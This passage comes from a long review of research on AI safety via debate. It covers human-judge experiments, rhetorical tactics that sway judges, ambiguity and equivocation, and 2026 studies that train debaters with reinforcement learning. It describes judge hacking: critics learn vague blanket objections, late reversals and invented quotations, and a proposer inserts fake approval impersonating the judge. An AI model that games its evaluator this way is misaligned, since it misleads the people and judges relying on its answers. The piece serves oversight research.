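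Each participant first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anybody had developed supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In the consultancy version, the researchers told a single copy which statement to defend.

In total, 507 people took part in five experiments. The main comparison between debate and consultancy involved 172 of them:

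| | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 judges) | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy (80 judges) | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |

Debate changed far more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). Consultancy moved people in both directions about equally. It also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. AI can be very persuasive when it has no opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate money.

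The improvement is weaker evidence of how far a judge can be trusted. The debate group started below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. If all 92 judges had tossed a coin, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. The final scores of the two groups differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size, so the case for debate depends on how answers changed.

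Judges' earlier beliefs still mattered after the debate. Of the 45 judges who started with the wrong belief about the general topic, 9 chose the true statement before the debate and 20 afterwards, still fewer than half. Among the 47 who started with the right general belief, the number choosing the true statement rose from 29 to 33. A dishonest debater who knows what the judge believes could interpret an ambiguous claim to fit that belief. The researchers did not tell the debaters what the judges believed, so the experiment did not test this.

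### A rule against exploiting ambiguity

The same researchers required every debater to argue from an assigned general claim and never to assume its opposite. The debater defending the false statement about supersonic flights had to maintain throughout that nobody had developed aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound.

This rule was meant to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording. Developers train models to be truthful, so a model told to defend a false statement may look for a reading that makes it true. The two debaters could then defend the same position in different words.

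For example, the dishonest debater could say that supersonic passenger flights were "not viable" because they were too noisy to allow over land. That is compatible with the United States having banned them, so the honest debater would have little to refute. A judge could accept everything both debaters said and still not know which statement to choose. If the dishonest debater must also deny that the aircraft existed, the judge has a factual disagreement to decide.

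The rule restricts what a debater may assume, but debaters can still word their claims ambiguously. In the debate the researchers use to illustrate their interface, the dishonest debater keeps to the assigned position and argues, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This could mean that nobody had built a supersonic airliner, which is false. It could also mean that no airline was flying passengers in one when the ban took effect in 1973, which is true, since Concorde entered service in 1976.

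The experiment does not show how much the rule helped. The researchers used it in both debate and consultancy, so it cannot explain the difference between them, and they did not report a version without it. The rule could also have helped the honest side for a reason unrelated to ambiguity, since it is harder to deny that supersonic aircraft exist than to misdescribe American policy in the 1970s.

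Because the debaters argued from general claims, the researchers could also test whether judges had learned anything that applied beyond the statement being debated. They had 89 other people read a debate on one statement and then answer a question about a different statement on the same topic. The share who answered correctly, 58.4%, was not clearly better than guessing.

### Juries

Using several judges might correct individual misunderstandings. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this by sorting judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting the verdicts each judge gave alone, before any group discussion. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

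Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, people read a debate and then talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When each person instead discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

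A jury's vote, like a majority vote over pieces of evidence, corrects only mistakes that are made independently. If an ambiguous sentence leads all three judges to the same wrong reading, they will all vote for the wrong answer. The gains from voting on science claims therefore do not show that a jury would catch equivocation.

### Rhetoric that sways judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a debater can win votes through style. Language models argued about four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, in three speeches each. Both could use only facts from the story, and the judges read only the debate.

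The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to use one of four tactics:

- **Anchoring:** organising the argument around facts stated at the beginning.
- **Verbosity:** using more words and supporting detail than necessary.
- **Fallacies:** relying on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** using legal or technical language to sound more authoritative.

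This produced 64 altered debates and 4 unaltered ones, and each of 369 participants judged one of them. The honest and dishonest sides used the tactics equally often.

On average, a tactic moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. Jargon or long speeches not selected this way might have less effect.

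The tactics seem to have mainly helped the second speaker. In the unaltered debates, 71% of judges chose the side that spoke first. This fell to 50% when the second speaker used a tactic, and was 67% when the first speaker used one. Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, so the comparison is rough.

Judges were also right more often when the honest side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The honest side spoke first in two stories and second in two others, so the gap could also come from differences in the stories' difficulty. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another.

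Recognising a tactic did not make judges more accurate. The 88 judges who correctly identified which side had used one chose that side less often than other judges did (48% compared with 63%). But they picked the real culprit about as often (52% compared with 51%), because the honest side used the tactics too. In debates where the researchers had added no bias, 49% of judges still reported it, compared with 55% in altered debates. If judges penalised everything that looked like a trick, they would often penalise honest debaters.

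### Eight judges who noticed an inconsistency

Liu and colleagues asked participants to explain their verdicts and sorted 242 of the explanations by the main reason given. Nine participants had based their decision on an inconsistency in a story or in somebody's testimony. Eight of them had judged a debate in which one side used a tactic, and only two of the eight (25%) chose that side. Among the other participants who judged such debates and explained their verdicts, 119 of 188 (63%) chose the side that used the tactic.

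Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that paying attention to the logic of a debate helps judges resist manipulation. If they are right, that is encouraging for methods such as cross-examination, which try to show the judge a contradiction. But with only eight judges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

All nine had also read the same story, the one on which judges did best, and they all picked the real culprit. Whether they chose the side using a tactic therefore depended only on which side the researchers had assigned it to. The dishonest side must have had the tactic in six of the eight debates, and the honest side in the other two. These judges may have resisted manipulation because they looked for inconsistencies, or because the case was easy.

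The judges also wrote their explanations after deciding, so an inconsistency they cited may have been a justification they found later. Even if inconsistencies did determine their verdicts, a debater's use of a word in two senses can be harder to notice than a contradiction in a suspect's testimony, because the wording stays the same.

### Why the results differ

The experiments gave judges very different amounts of help:

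| Debate | Could judges read the source? | Turns per side | Could judges ask questions? | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, one argument each | For 90 seconds | 1 | No | 72% |
| Stories, with replies | For up to five minutes | 2 | No | 72% |
| Hidden stories, human debaters | No | 2.7 on average | Yes | 84% |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 | No | 3.8 on average | Yes | 78% |
| Science claims | No | 3 | No | 58% |
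| Detective stories, unaltered | No | 3 | No | 51% |

The last column does not rank the methods, because the questions differed in difficulty. It is more useful to ask what each debate added.

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why their debates helped and those of Parrish and colleagues did not. The judges in Michael's study could not search the story, so they needed the debaters, and they could ask questions. The debaters also never knew which turn would be the last, so they always had to expect an answer to a false claim.

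The judges of the detective debates could not read the stories either, but they did no better than chance in the unaltered debates, so hiding the source is not enough by itself. These judges could not ask about a missing fact, and for each story the researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom readers most often thought guilty. Both debaters also had to stick to the facts, which made it harder to catch the dishonest one in a plain falsehood.

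Debaters' skill matters too, though it helps both sides. GPT-4 was worse than the student debaters at finding evidence, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. This hurts the honest side more if the truth depends on one particular passage. But better debaters may discover dishonest strategies that the students missed. Michael and colleagues warn that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters were not good enough.

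Judges' prior beliefs probably explain some of the gap between the experiments on hidden stories and those on science claims. Giving up a wrong belief is harder than learning a fact about which one has no opinion. The AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* fit this pattern somewhat. Most of the commercial models already knew the answers to more than 80% of the questions, so they had little to learn from debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

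Results for confident judges also differed between experiments. In the experiments on science claims, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. In the detective debates, the 107 most confident judges were right less than half the time. Giving confident people more weight in a jury may therefore help on some questions and make no difference, or even do harm, on others.

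### Disputes about what words mean

Researchers have often removed ambiguity from these experiments before the debate starts. Parrish and colleagues discarded about 6% of the questions their writers had worked on because earlier readers had marked them as ambiguous. This makes it easier to say which answer is right, but it excludes cases where a debater could exploit a badly worded question.

Some ambiguous questions remained in the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues. When they read the arguments about four of the stories, they noticed that questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, often had two defensible answers. The arguments for these answers seemed more evenly matched, and the researchers suspected that such questions made debate especially difficult. They did not test this by comparing judges' accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on others.

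Michael and colleagues asked debaters to rate how clearly correct the official answers were, and the debaters rated the answers to 10% of the questions as completely arguable. Judges had to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so disputes about ambiguous questions became disputes about what the writer had probably meant. Every question in this experiment had a fixed answer, but people using a real debate system may not have decided what they mean. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters might need to ask the user before committing to an answer.

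They also came closest to counting disputes about meaning. Of the debates between people that judges got wrong, 8% (about two debates) depended on slight differences in meaning. In another 17% (about four), the judge had misread or misinterpreted the question. These figures cover only the judges' mistakes. Nobody counted how often a dishonest debater tried to shift the meaning of a claim and failed, so the figures do not show how well honest debaters dealt with such attempts.

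Liu and colleagues did not test equivocation in the detective debates either. They used seven other kinds of fallacy, including the straw man and begging the question.

None of these experiments compared judges who saw a debate containing an ambiguous claim with judges who saw the same debate with the claim made precise. None compared debates with and without a rule against ambiguity, either. So the 84% accuracy in the human debates could mean that honest debaters can usually expose a shift in meaning, or that the dishonest debaters rarely tried one.

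## What debaters learn when they are trained to win

The people in debate experiments had few chances to discover which dishonest tactics work. A model in training plays thousands of debates and may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses rather than to be right. This is known as judge hacking.

In 2026, two teams trained language models by debate on competition mathematics. In each experiment, one model acted as both the proposer, which solved a problem, and the critic, which tried to convince a judge that the solution was wrong. The researchers didn't assign the proposer an answer to defend. They used the true answers to measure the debaters' progress but not to reward them.

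An AI critic can win by pointing out an error that the judge can check, or by making an accusation too general to check. The two experiments give some evidence about which kind training rewards.

### Better solutions, worse criticism

The smaller experiment, from July 2026, used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters as both debaters and a Llama model with 8 billion as the judge. In the short version, the judge read a solution and one critique. The long version added a reply from the proposer and then a final statement from the critic.

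In both versions, the proposer got better at solving new problems. It was more accurate than a model trained on the same judge's verdicts without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on the true answers.

In the long version, however, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms, calling it "incomplete" or "not sufficient as a proof". These objections do not identify a faulty step, and they rely on the vagueness of words such as "complete".

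The critic also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, which gave the proposer nothing to answer, and then to call it wrong in its final statement. The judge could see both statements and still sided with the critic. This is discouraging for methods that rely on showing the judge a contradiction, although a larger model might have noticed the contradiction. The 30-billion-parameter model, when used as the judge, also rejected more correct solutions over time, but the change was slower and smaller.

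Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 25% and 10%. It now rejects most correct solutions, but it still accepts them more often than wrong ones. The training signal does weaken as the judge accepts fewer solutions. If it accepts only 5%, it will reject all eight attempts at a problem about two thirds of the time, and the proposer will learn nothing from them.

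These results come from a single run of each version, and the team put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind study published in August 2026, also notes that the model could already solve most of these problems before training.

### Training against a judge with and without a critic

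The DeepMind researchers used harder problems and larger models. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| What determined the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
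| The judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers: (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The gain of two percentage points is small, but debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell, even as the judge gave higher and higher scores. This stability matters because developers who do not know the true answers cannot tell when to stop training. Some of it may reflect slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on training the proposer.

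One problem shows what the model learned without a critic. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

The model assumed that letter 9 always arrives right after lunch and that the secretary types it first, which gave 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, so the right answer is 704. The model then added made-up approval to its solution, including "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic) and "Easy win". The judge repeated the false assumption and accepted the answer. Well past the halfway point of training, almost every solution included remarks in which the model impersonated the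 judge or the critic.

### Four kinds of criticism

The proposer no longer did this when a critic was present. In sample debates from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic makes specific objections, some true and some false, as well as vague ones.

In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. It calculated that one of the sums had to be at least 3.62 and assumed it could equal 3.62. The critic objected that at this value, an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. Because the objection identified a specific error, the judge knew exactly what to check and rejected the answer, which was about 15.86 instead of the correct 15.97.

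In another debate, the proposer correctly found the two values of *x* for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the proposer had applied a condition to a case where it did not hold. This objection was just as specific but false, because the proposer had handled that case separately. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled for the proposer.

The third example comes from a test with a weaker judge. The critic asked the judge to "carefully examine" how the proposer had calculated a derivative, without saying what was wrong with it. The calculation was correct, and the judge sided with the proposer after reading its reply. The critic may not have learned this tactic in training, since one of the study's prompts told it to direct the judge's attention to part of the solution if it could not find a mistake.

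In debates with the weaker judge, the critic also often bluffed by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Software could catch the invented quotations by comparing them with the solution, as in the experiments with hidden stories.

Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. Under one prompt, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions and treat misleading the judge as a failure. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving the same way as a critic prompted to attack. The reward went up whenever the judge rejected a solution, and this overrode the instructions.

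### Why the critic had to be brief

These results depended on limiting the length of critiques. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that in early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer texts and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Long arguments can sway human judges too. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated the debate. The researchers concluded that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the debaters.

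A short limit also makes it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle mistake, as it did for honest debaters in OpenAI's physics debates.

Letting the proposer reply helped when the judge was weak. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. When the proposer could reply, accuracy came close to the normal judge's without a reply. But the proposer also learned to write in capitals and make accusations against the critic, so the reply improved the solutions without making the debate more honest.

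In a separate test, the researchers used true answers to train the critic on solutions from a model that did not change. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether each solution was correct, but improved slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy, or that the judge was too unlikely to change its verdict. This is a problem for debate, which assumes that a debater who knows the truth can usually find a way to show it.

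Making solutions easier to read was not enough either. When the model had to write in short, numbered steps and had no critic, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### Choosing the best of many arguments

Training debaters is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated it by having models write many arguments and keeping the ones the judge scored highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This cost about $500 per question, and the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

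On programming problems, choosing the solutions that a weaker judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critique prevented this. A reply from the proposer helped further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal mathematical proofs.

Using the most effective of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference on average. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques usually helped much more. The critic might therefore not need training, but the DeepMind researchers thought it did, because a fixed critic was no better than none in their early runs. The results may differ because a proposer learns to beat a fixed critic over a long training run, but has no chance to learn when solutions are only chosen from an existing set.

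Critiques did differ on individual questions. In one problem, a person starts at the centre of a network with several arms and keeps moving to a neighboring point at random. A program has to calculate how many moves it takes, on average, to visit every point. The proposer's formula was wrong, and two critiques attacked it:

- **The weaker critique** said that such a simple formula could not be right in general. It tried a network with two arms of one point each, miscalculated the answer as 6 and found that the formula agreed. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct.
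- **The stronger critique** tried the same network and said that the answer was 4, so the formula's answer of 6 was wrong. The judge gave the program no chance of being correct.

The right answer is 5, which counts one move to reach an arm, one to return and an average of three more to reach the other arm. So the judge reached the right verdict because of a specific objection that was itself miscalculated. Such an objection is easy to check, but that helps only if the judge checks it.

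### When an AI judge benefits from a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested debate without training or selection. Their critic was free to agree with the proposer. The table gives macro-F1 scores (out of 1, with correct and incorrect solutions counting equally) for judges who read different amounts of material:

| Task and judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
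|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Visual puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |

A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further replies added little. In the last row, debate was no better than letting the judge read the solution alone. It beat the version in which the author defended its own solution only because that defence made the judge perform worse.

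According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, a critic helps if it is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and if the judge checks the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts by one judge, gpt-oss-20B, on programming problems. It did its own checking in 82% of them when it was given only the author's argument, but in 31% after a full debate, when it tended to summarise the critic's disagreement instead of testing it.

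Debate also helps better judges less. When the researchers replaced the Qwen judge on programming problems with a model as large as the debaters, debate's lead over the author's own defence shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

Even a good critic can mislead a judge that relies on it when the critic is wrong. Elasky and colleagues found that the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it gets right, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this drop is probably because critics make mistakes on harder questions, but the researchers suspect that the judge often just adopted the critic's opinion.

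A commenter objected that this was a "scaffolded grader" rather than a debate, because the critic didn't have to oppose the proposer. The results show that a weak judge can benefit from a critic that tries to be accurate, but they are much weaker evidence about a critic trained to get every solution rejected.

### Ways to discourage empty criticism

One suggestion from the July experiment was to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer could show that a criticism was spurious. But a proposer that benefits from this penalty will call every criticism spurious, so someone still has to decide which ones are. If the judge decides, the penalty depends on the same judgement that the critic has learned to exploit.

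The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. Suppose a spurious criticism of a correct solution wins 30% of the time, a win is worth one point, and the proposer can expose 10% of such criticisms. The penalty then has to be more than three points for spurious criticisms to lose points on average. If the judge also mistakes 5% of genuine criticisms for spurious ones, an honest critic will lose an average of at least 0.15 points to penalties each time it points out a real error.

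The team also suggested having both sides write their final statements at the same time. This would remove the critic's advantage of speaking last and let the proposer repeat its strongest points in its own final statement. The proposer still could not answer an accusation that appears only in the critic's final statement. Banning new arguments in final statements, as in policy debate, would help prevent such accusations. Neither rule would stop a critic from calling a solution incomplete in its first statement and repeating the claim in its last.

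A more direct solution is to require every objection to name the faulty step. The judge could then dismiss the objection "not sufficient as a proof" without evaluating the whole solution. However, the false objection about the geometric sequence would also meet this requirement, so the rule works only if the judge checks the step that each objection names.

A stricter rule could require critics to give an example in which the solution fails, but that would exclude some correct objections. In one debate run by Arcadia Alignment, a critic suspected that a program's search method could miss the best answer. It tried two examples, and the program handled both correctly. The critic then insisted that "carefully chosen values" would make it fail. The program was wrong, even though the critic's claim sounded like a bluff. The rule would also exclude an honest critic facing an obfuscated argument,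 who could not even say which step was flawed.

Asking the judge for concrete evidence can also backfire. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge was told to find a specific failing input before rejecting a program. In some debates where both debaters correctly said the program worked, the judge invented a failing input, often by making an arithmetic mistake. Removing this instruction and three others raised the Qwen judge's score from 0.692 to 0.774 when only the program's author defended it, but made little difference in debates. The researchers removed all four at once, so the change cannot be attributed to this instruction alone.

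### Does it matter if the critic lies?

In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers argue that a dishonest critic may be acceptable. Users of the trained model will see only the proposer's first answer. The critic's role is to challenge that answer as hard as possible, much as a lawyer argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. If a solution has to survive unfair attacks as well as fair ones, the proposer has a strong incentive to make it correct and clear. Both training experiments partly support this, because solutions improved even though the critic often misled the judge.

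But the proposer learns only from the judge's verdicts. If the critic can get correct and incorrect solutions rejected equally often, training no longer favors correct solutions. Accuracy collapsed without a word limit, which suggests that this is a practical danger. The researchers say that the critic's behavior does not inspire confidence, and that limiting the length of its critiques might keep it from explaining real flaws.

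Dishonesty might also spread from one role to the other. The same post warns that a model rewarded for cheating on programming tests might learn more generally that the ends justify the means. In these experiments, the critic and the proposer were the same model, so rewarding the critic for bluffing might have a similar effect on the proposer. The studies measured whether the proposer's final answers were correct, which would not reveal such a change. Training two separate models would reduce this risk but take twice as much memory.

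The argument for tolerating lies also does not cover debates that people use to make decisions. Someone who reads a debate to find out whether a medical claim is true relies on the critic as well as the proposer. The researchers mention another such use, in which developers occasionally run a full debate on a deployed model's answer to catch bad behavior.

### What mathematics leaves out

Late in training, the DeepMind critic sometimes claimed that a competition problem was ambiguous, for example because it did not say whether numbers had to be real or could be complex. This claim won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Competition problems have one correct answer, and mathematical convention usually settles what their terms mean, so there was good reason to reject the claim.

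Some mathematical terms have more than one accepted definition. In the debate about the geometric sequence, one of the proposer's two answers gives the sequence −2, 0, 0. Some textbooks do not count this as geometric because they require the ratio between terms to be nonzero. The critic could have raised this but instead accused the proposer of faulty logic.

In most subjects, a complaint about ambiguity is harder to dismiss. If a proposer says that a policy "works", the critic may be right that the word has two relevant meanings, or may be looking for an excuse to reject a clear answer. A critic rewarded for every rejection has an incentive to complain in both cases. The proposer might learn to write more precisely, or to choose words vague enough to reinterpret when challenged. Neither training experiment could show which it would learn, because the researchers scored solutions by their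 final answers, which were numbers with a fixed meaning.

The experiments also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Each solution was short enough for the critic to read in full, and the critic could often tell whether it was correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* likewise notes that the theory of obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to its debates. The judge in the DeepMind study also had to rule on the final answer, not on a disputed step. Even if the critic found a mistake in the reasoning, the judge might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong.

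## Testing whether a debate exposes ambiguous claims

Someone who plans to rely on a debate can test its rules by planting ambiguous claims and counting how often the dishonest side wins. The test described here combines parts of published experiments, but nobody has reported running them together.

### Planting the claims

Each ambiguous claim needs matched versions with the meaning fixed. Suppose that a buyer can do without a car only if the station is a short walk away. The estate agent's claim then provides five test items:

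| The debater says that the buyer needs no car because the flat is | The truth | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| five minutes from the station | Five minutes by car | Reject |
| a five-minute drive from the station | Five minutes by car | Reject |
| a five-minute walk from the station | Five minutes by car | Reject |
| five minutes from the station | Five minutes on foot | Accept |
| a five-minute walk from the station | Five minutes on foot | Accept |

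If judges reject the second and third items much more often than the first, the ambiguity is helping the dishonest debater. The fourth item has the same wording as the first but is honest, so a judge who rejects everything unclear will wrongly reject it.

Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, made matched sentences by changing a single word. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" has two plausible meanings, but replacing "telescope" with "dress" leaves only one, because people don't use a dress to see. Such small changes keep the length and subject the same, so neither can explain a difference in the results.

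People outside the debates should check the test items. For *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a set of test arguments containing logical fallacies, annotators checked that each planted equivocation used a word with several senses to link unrelated things. Asking a few laypeople what each claim means would also help. If they all give the same answer, the claim is probably not ambiguous to the judges either.

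The dishonest debater should know both meanings and earn a reward for winning. The honest debater should know the facts, but nobody should point out the ambiguity, because noticing it is part of the task. Planted claims may be easier to expose than those a debater would discover in training, so a second round should let debaters write their own arguments and reward them for any that fool the judge.

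### Choosing the comparisons

To separate the effects of two rules, such as defining key terms and allowing cross-examination, the test needs six conditions:

1. The judge reads the claim alone.
2. A consultant defends the claim.
3. Two debaters argue with neither rule.
4. They argue with definitions only.
5. They argue with cross-examination only.
6. They argue with both rules.

The last condition shows whether cross-examination still helps once debaters have defined their terms. Experimenters should assign judges to conditions at random, and no judge should see two versions of the same claim, since the precise version reveals the ambiguity in the other.

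Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses what to defend, would be a fairer comparison with debate. Debate also gives the judge work from two debaters rather than one consultant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* controlled for this by adding a second, independent consultant, and debate still did better on programming problems.

Speeches after the opening statements added little in that study. They may matter more when a claim is ambiguous, because a debater has no reason to switch meanings until someone challenges the first meaning.

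### What to measure

Judges can become more suspicious of all claims without any change in their overall accuracy. Suppose cross-examination raises the share of dishonest ambiguous claims that judges reject from 60% to 75%, but also raises the share of honest ones they reject from 10% to 25%. If there are equal numbers of honest and dishonest claims, accuracy is 75% both before and after. The test should therefore report wrongful rejections separately. In the experiments where debate helped, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, while wrongful rejections stayed roughly the same.

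Accuracy is also misleading if most of the claims are true. A judge who accepts every claim is 80% accurate when 80% of claims are true, but has a macro-F1 score of 0.44 because the F1 score for false claims is zero.

A judge can also reach the right verdict without noticing the change in meaning. After giving a verdict, each judge should write down any word whose meaning changed, along with both meanings. Graders who do not know which rules the debate used can then compare these answers with the planted ambiguity. Judges should do the same for the precise versions, since people often report tricks in debates that contain none.

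### How many verdicts are enough

Suppose judges are right 60% of the time without a rule and the test should be able to detect an improvement to 75%. A common standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. This means that a useless rule will appear to make a difference 5% of the time, and a real improvement of this size will show up 80% of the time. The number of verdicts needed in each condition is

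(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

or about 150. With six conditions, and both honest and dishonest versions of the ambiguous claims, that comes to 1,800 verdicts. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% would take about 350 per condition.

Showing that a rule helps *more* with ambiguous claims than with precise ones is harder, because it requires comparing two changes in accuracy. If the rule raises accuracy from 60% to 75% on ambiguous claims and leaves it at 80% on precise ones, the test needs about 260 verdicts on each type of claim with the rule and another 260 on each without it.

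These figures assume independent verdicts. If each judge gives five verdicts and the correlation between them is 0.1, the number of verdicts needed rises from 150 to 210. Even then, the test compares rules and does not establish that judges are reliable. If 142 of 150 verdicts are right, the true rate of correct verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 97%.

### Finding ambiguous claims automatically

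A program that flags ambiguous claims could suggest what the honest debater should ask about. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 questions. One of the ambiguous questions was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also flagged many clear ones. When the models simply had to answer, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. A debate system would therefore have to ask explicitly whether a claim is ambiguous.

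The models also tended to overlook unclear scope. For example, the answer to a question about where fighting took place in the First World War could be a continent or the site of a single battle. The dispute about whether an iceberg's "displacement" includes the air bubble is similar.

Newer models did well on an easier task in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026). Each business problem contained three planted ambiguities, and the models had to name exactly three types from a list. In a debate, nobody can tell the model how many ambiguities to look for. About 96% of the types that Gemini 2.5 Pro named were correct. All four models were very good at spotting imprecise definitions, but DeepSeek 3.2 struggled with ambiguous language and GPT-5.1 missed more ambiguities because it was cautious.

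Rephrasing a claim before checking it can hide its ambiguity. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* that a model has to interpret a question to paraphrase it, and may settle on one meaning in the process. They instead made small mechanical changes, such as replacing "Who's" with "Who is", and measured how much the model's answers varied. They scored detectors by how often an ambiguous question ranked above a clear one, so guessing scores 0.5. On text questions, asking small models directly scored 0.50 to 0.55, and the new methods scored 0.50 to 0.65, which is still too unreliable to use alone.

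A model may contain information about ambiguity that its answers do not reflect. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that models with about seven billion parameters did poorly when asked whether a sentence was ambiguous, and one answered "yes" almost every time. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of two of the models was right at least 90% of the time. But all 142 sentences in that experiment were variations on the telescope sentence, so the classifier may only have learned which objects people look through.

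More background knowledge can make a model worse at noticing that a claim is incomplete. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers removed essential words, such as "between the user and the system", from definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one other model rejected. The researchers think the reasoning models filled in the missing words from background knowledge. A strong judge might fill in the gaps in a debater's vague claim in the same way.

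*Safe Autoformalization* (2026) describes a method for finding a question that would clarify an ambiguous claim. It looks for the weakest precise statements that would make the claim true and the strongest precise statements that follow from it. Suppose an agent claims that a flat is five minutes from the station. If the flat is a five-minute walk away, the claim is true on both readings, walking and driving. If the claim is true on at least one reading, the flat is at most a five-minute drive away. These two statements differ when the flat is five minutes away by car but not on foot, so the question to ask is whether one can walk it in five minutes. The method guarantees its results only if a language model correctly makes every judgement about whether one statement follows from another.

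### Finding evasive answers automatically

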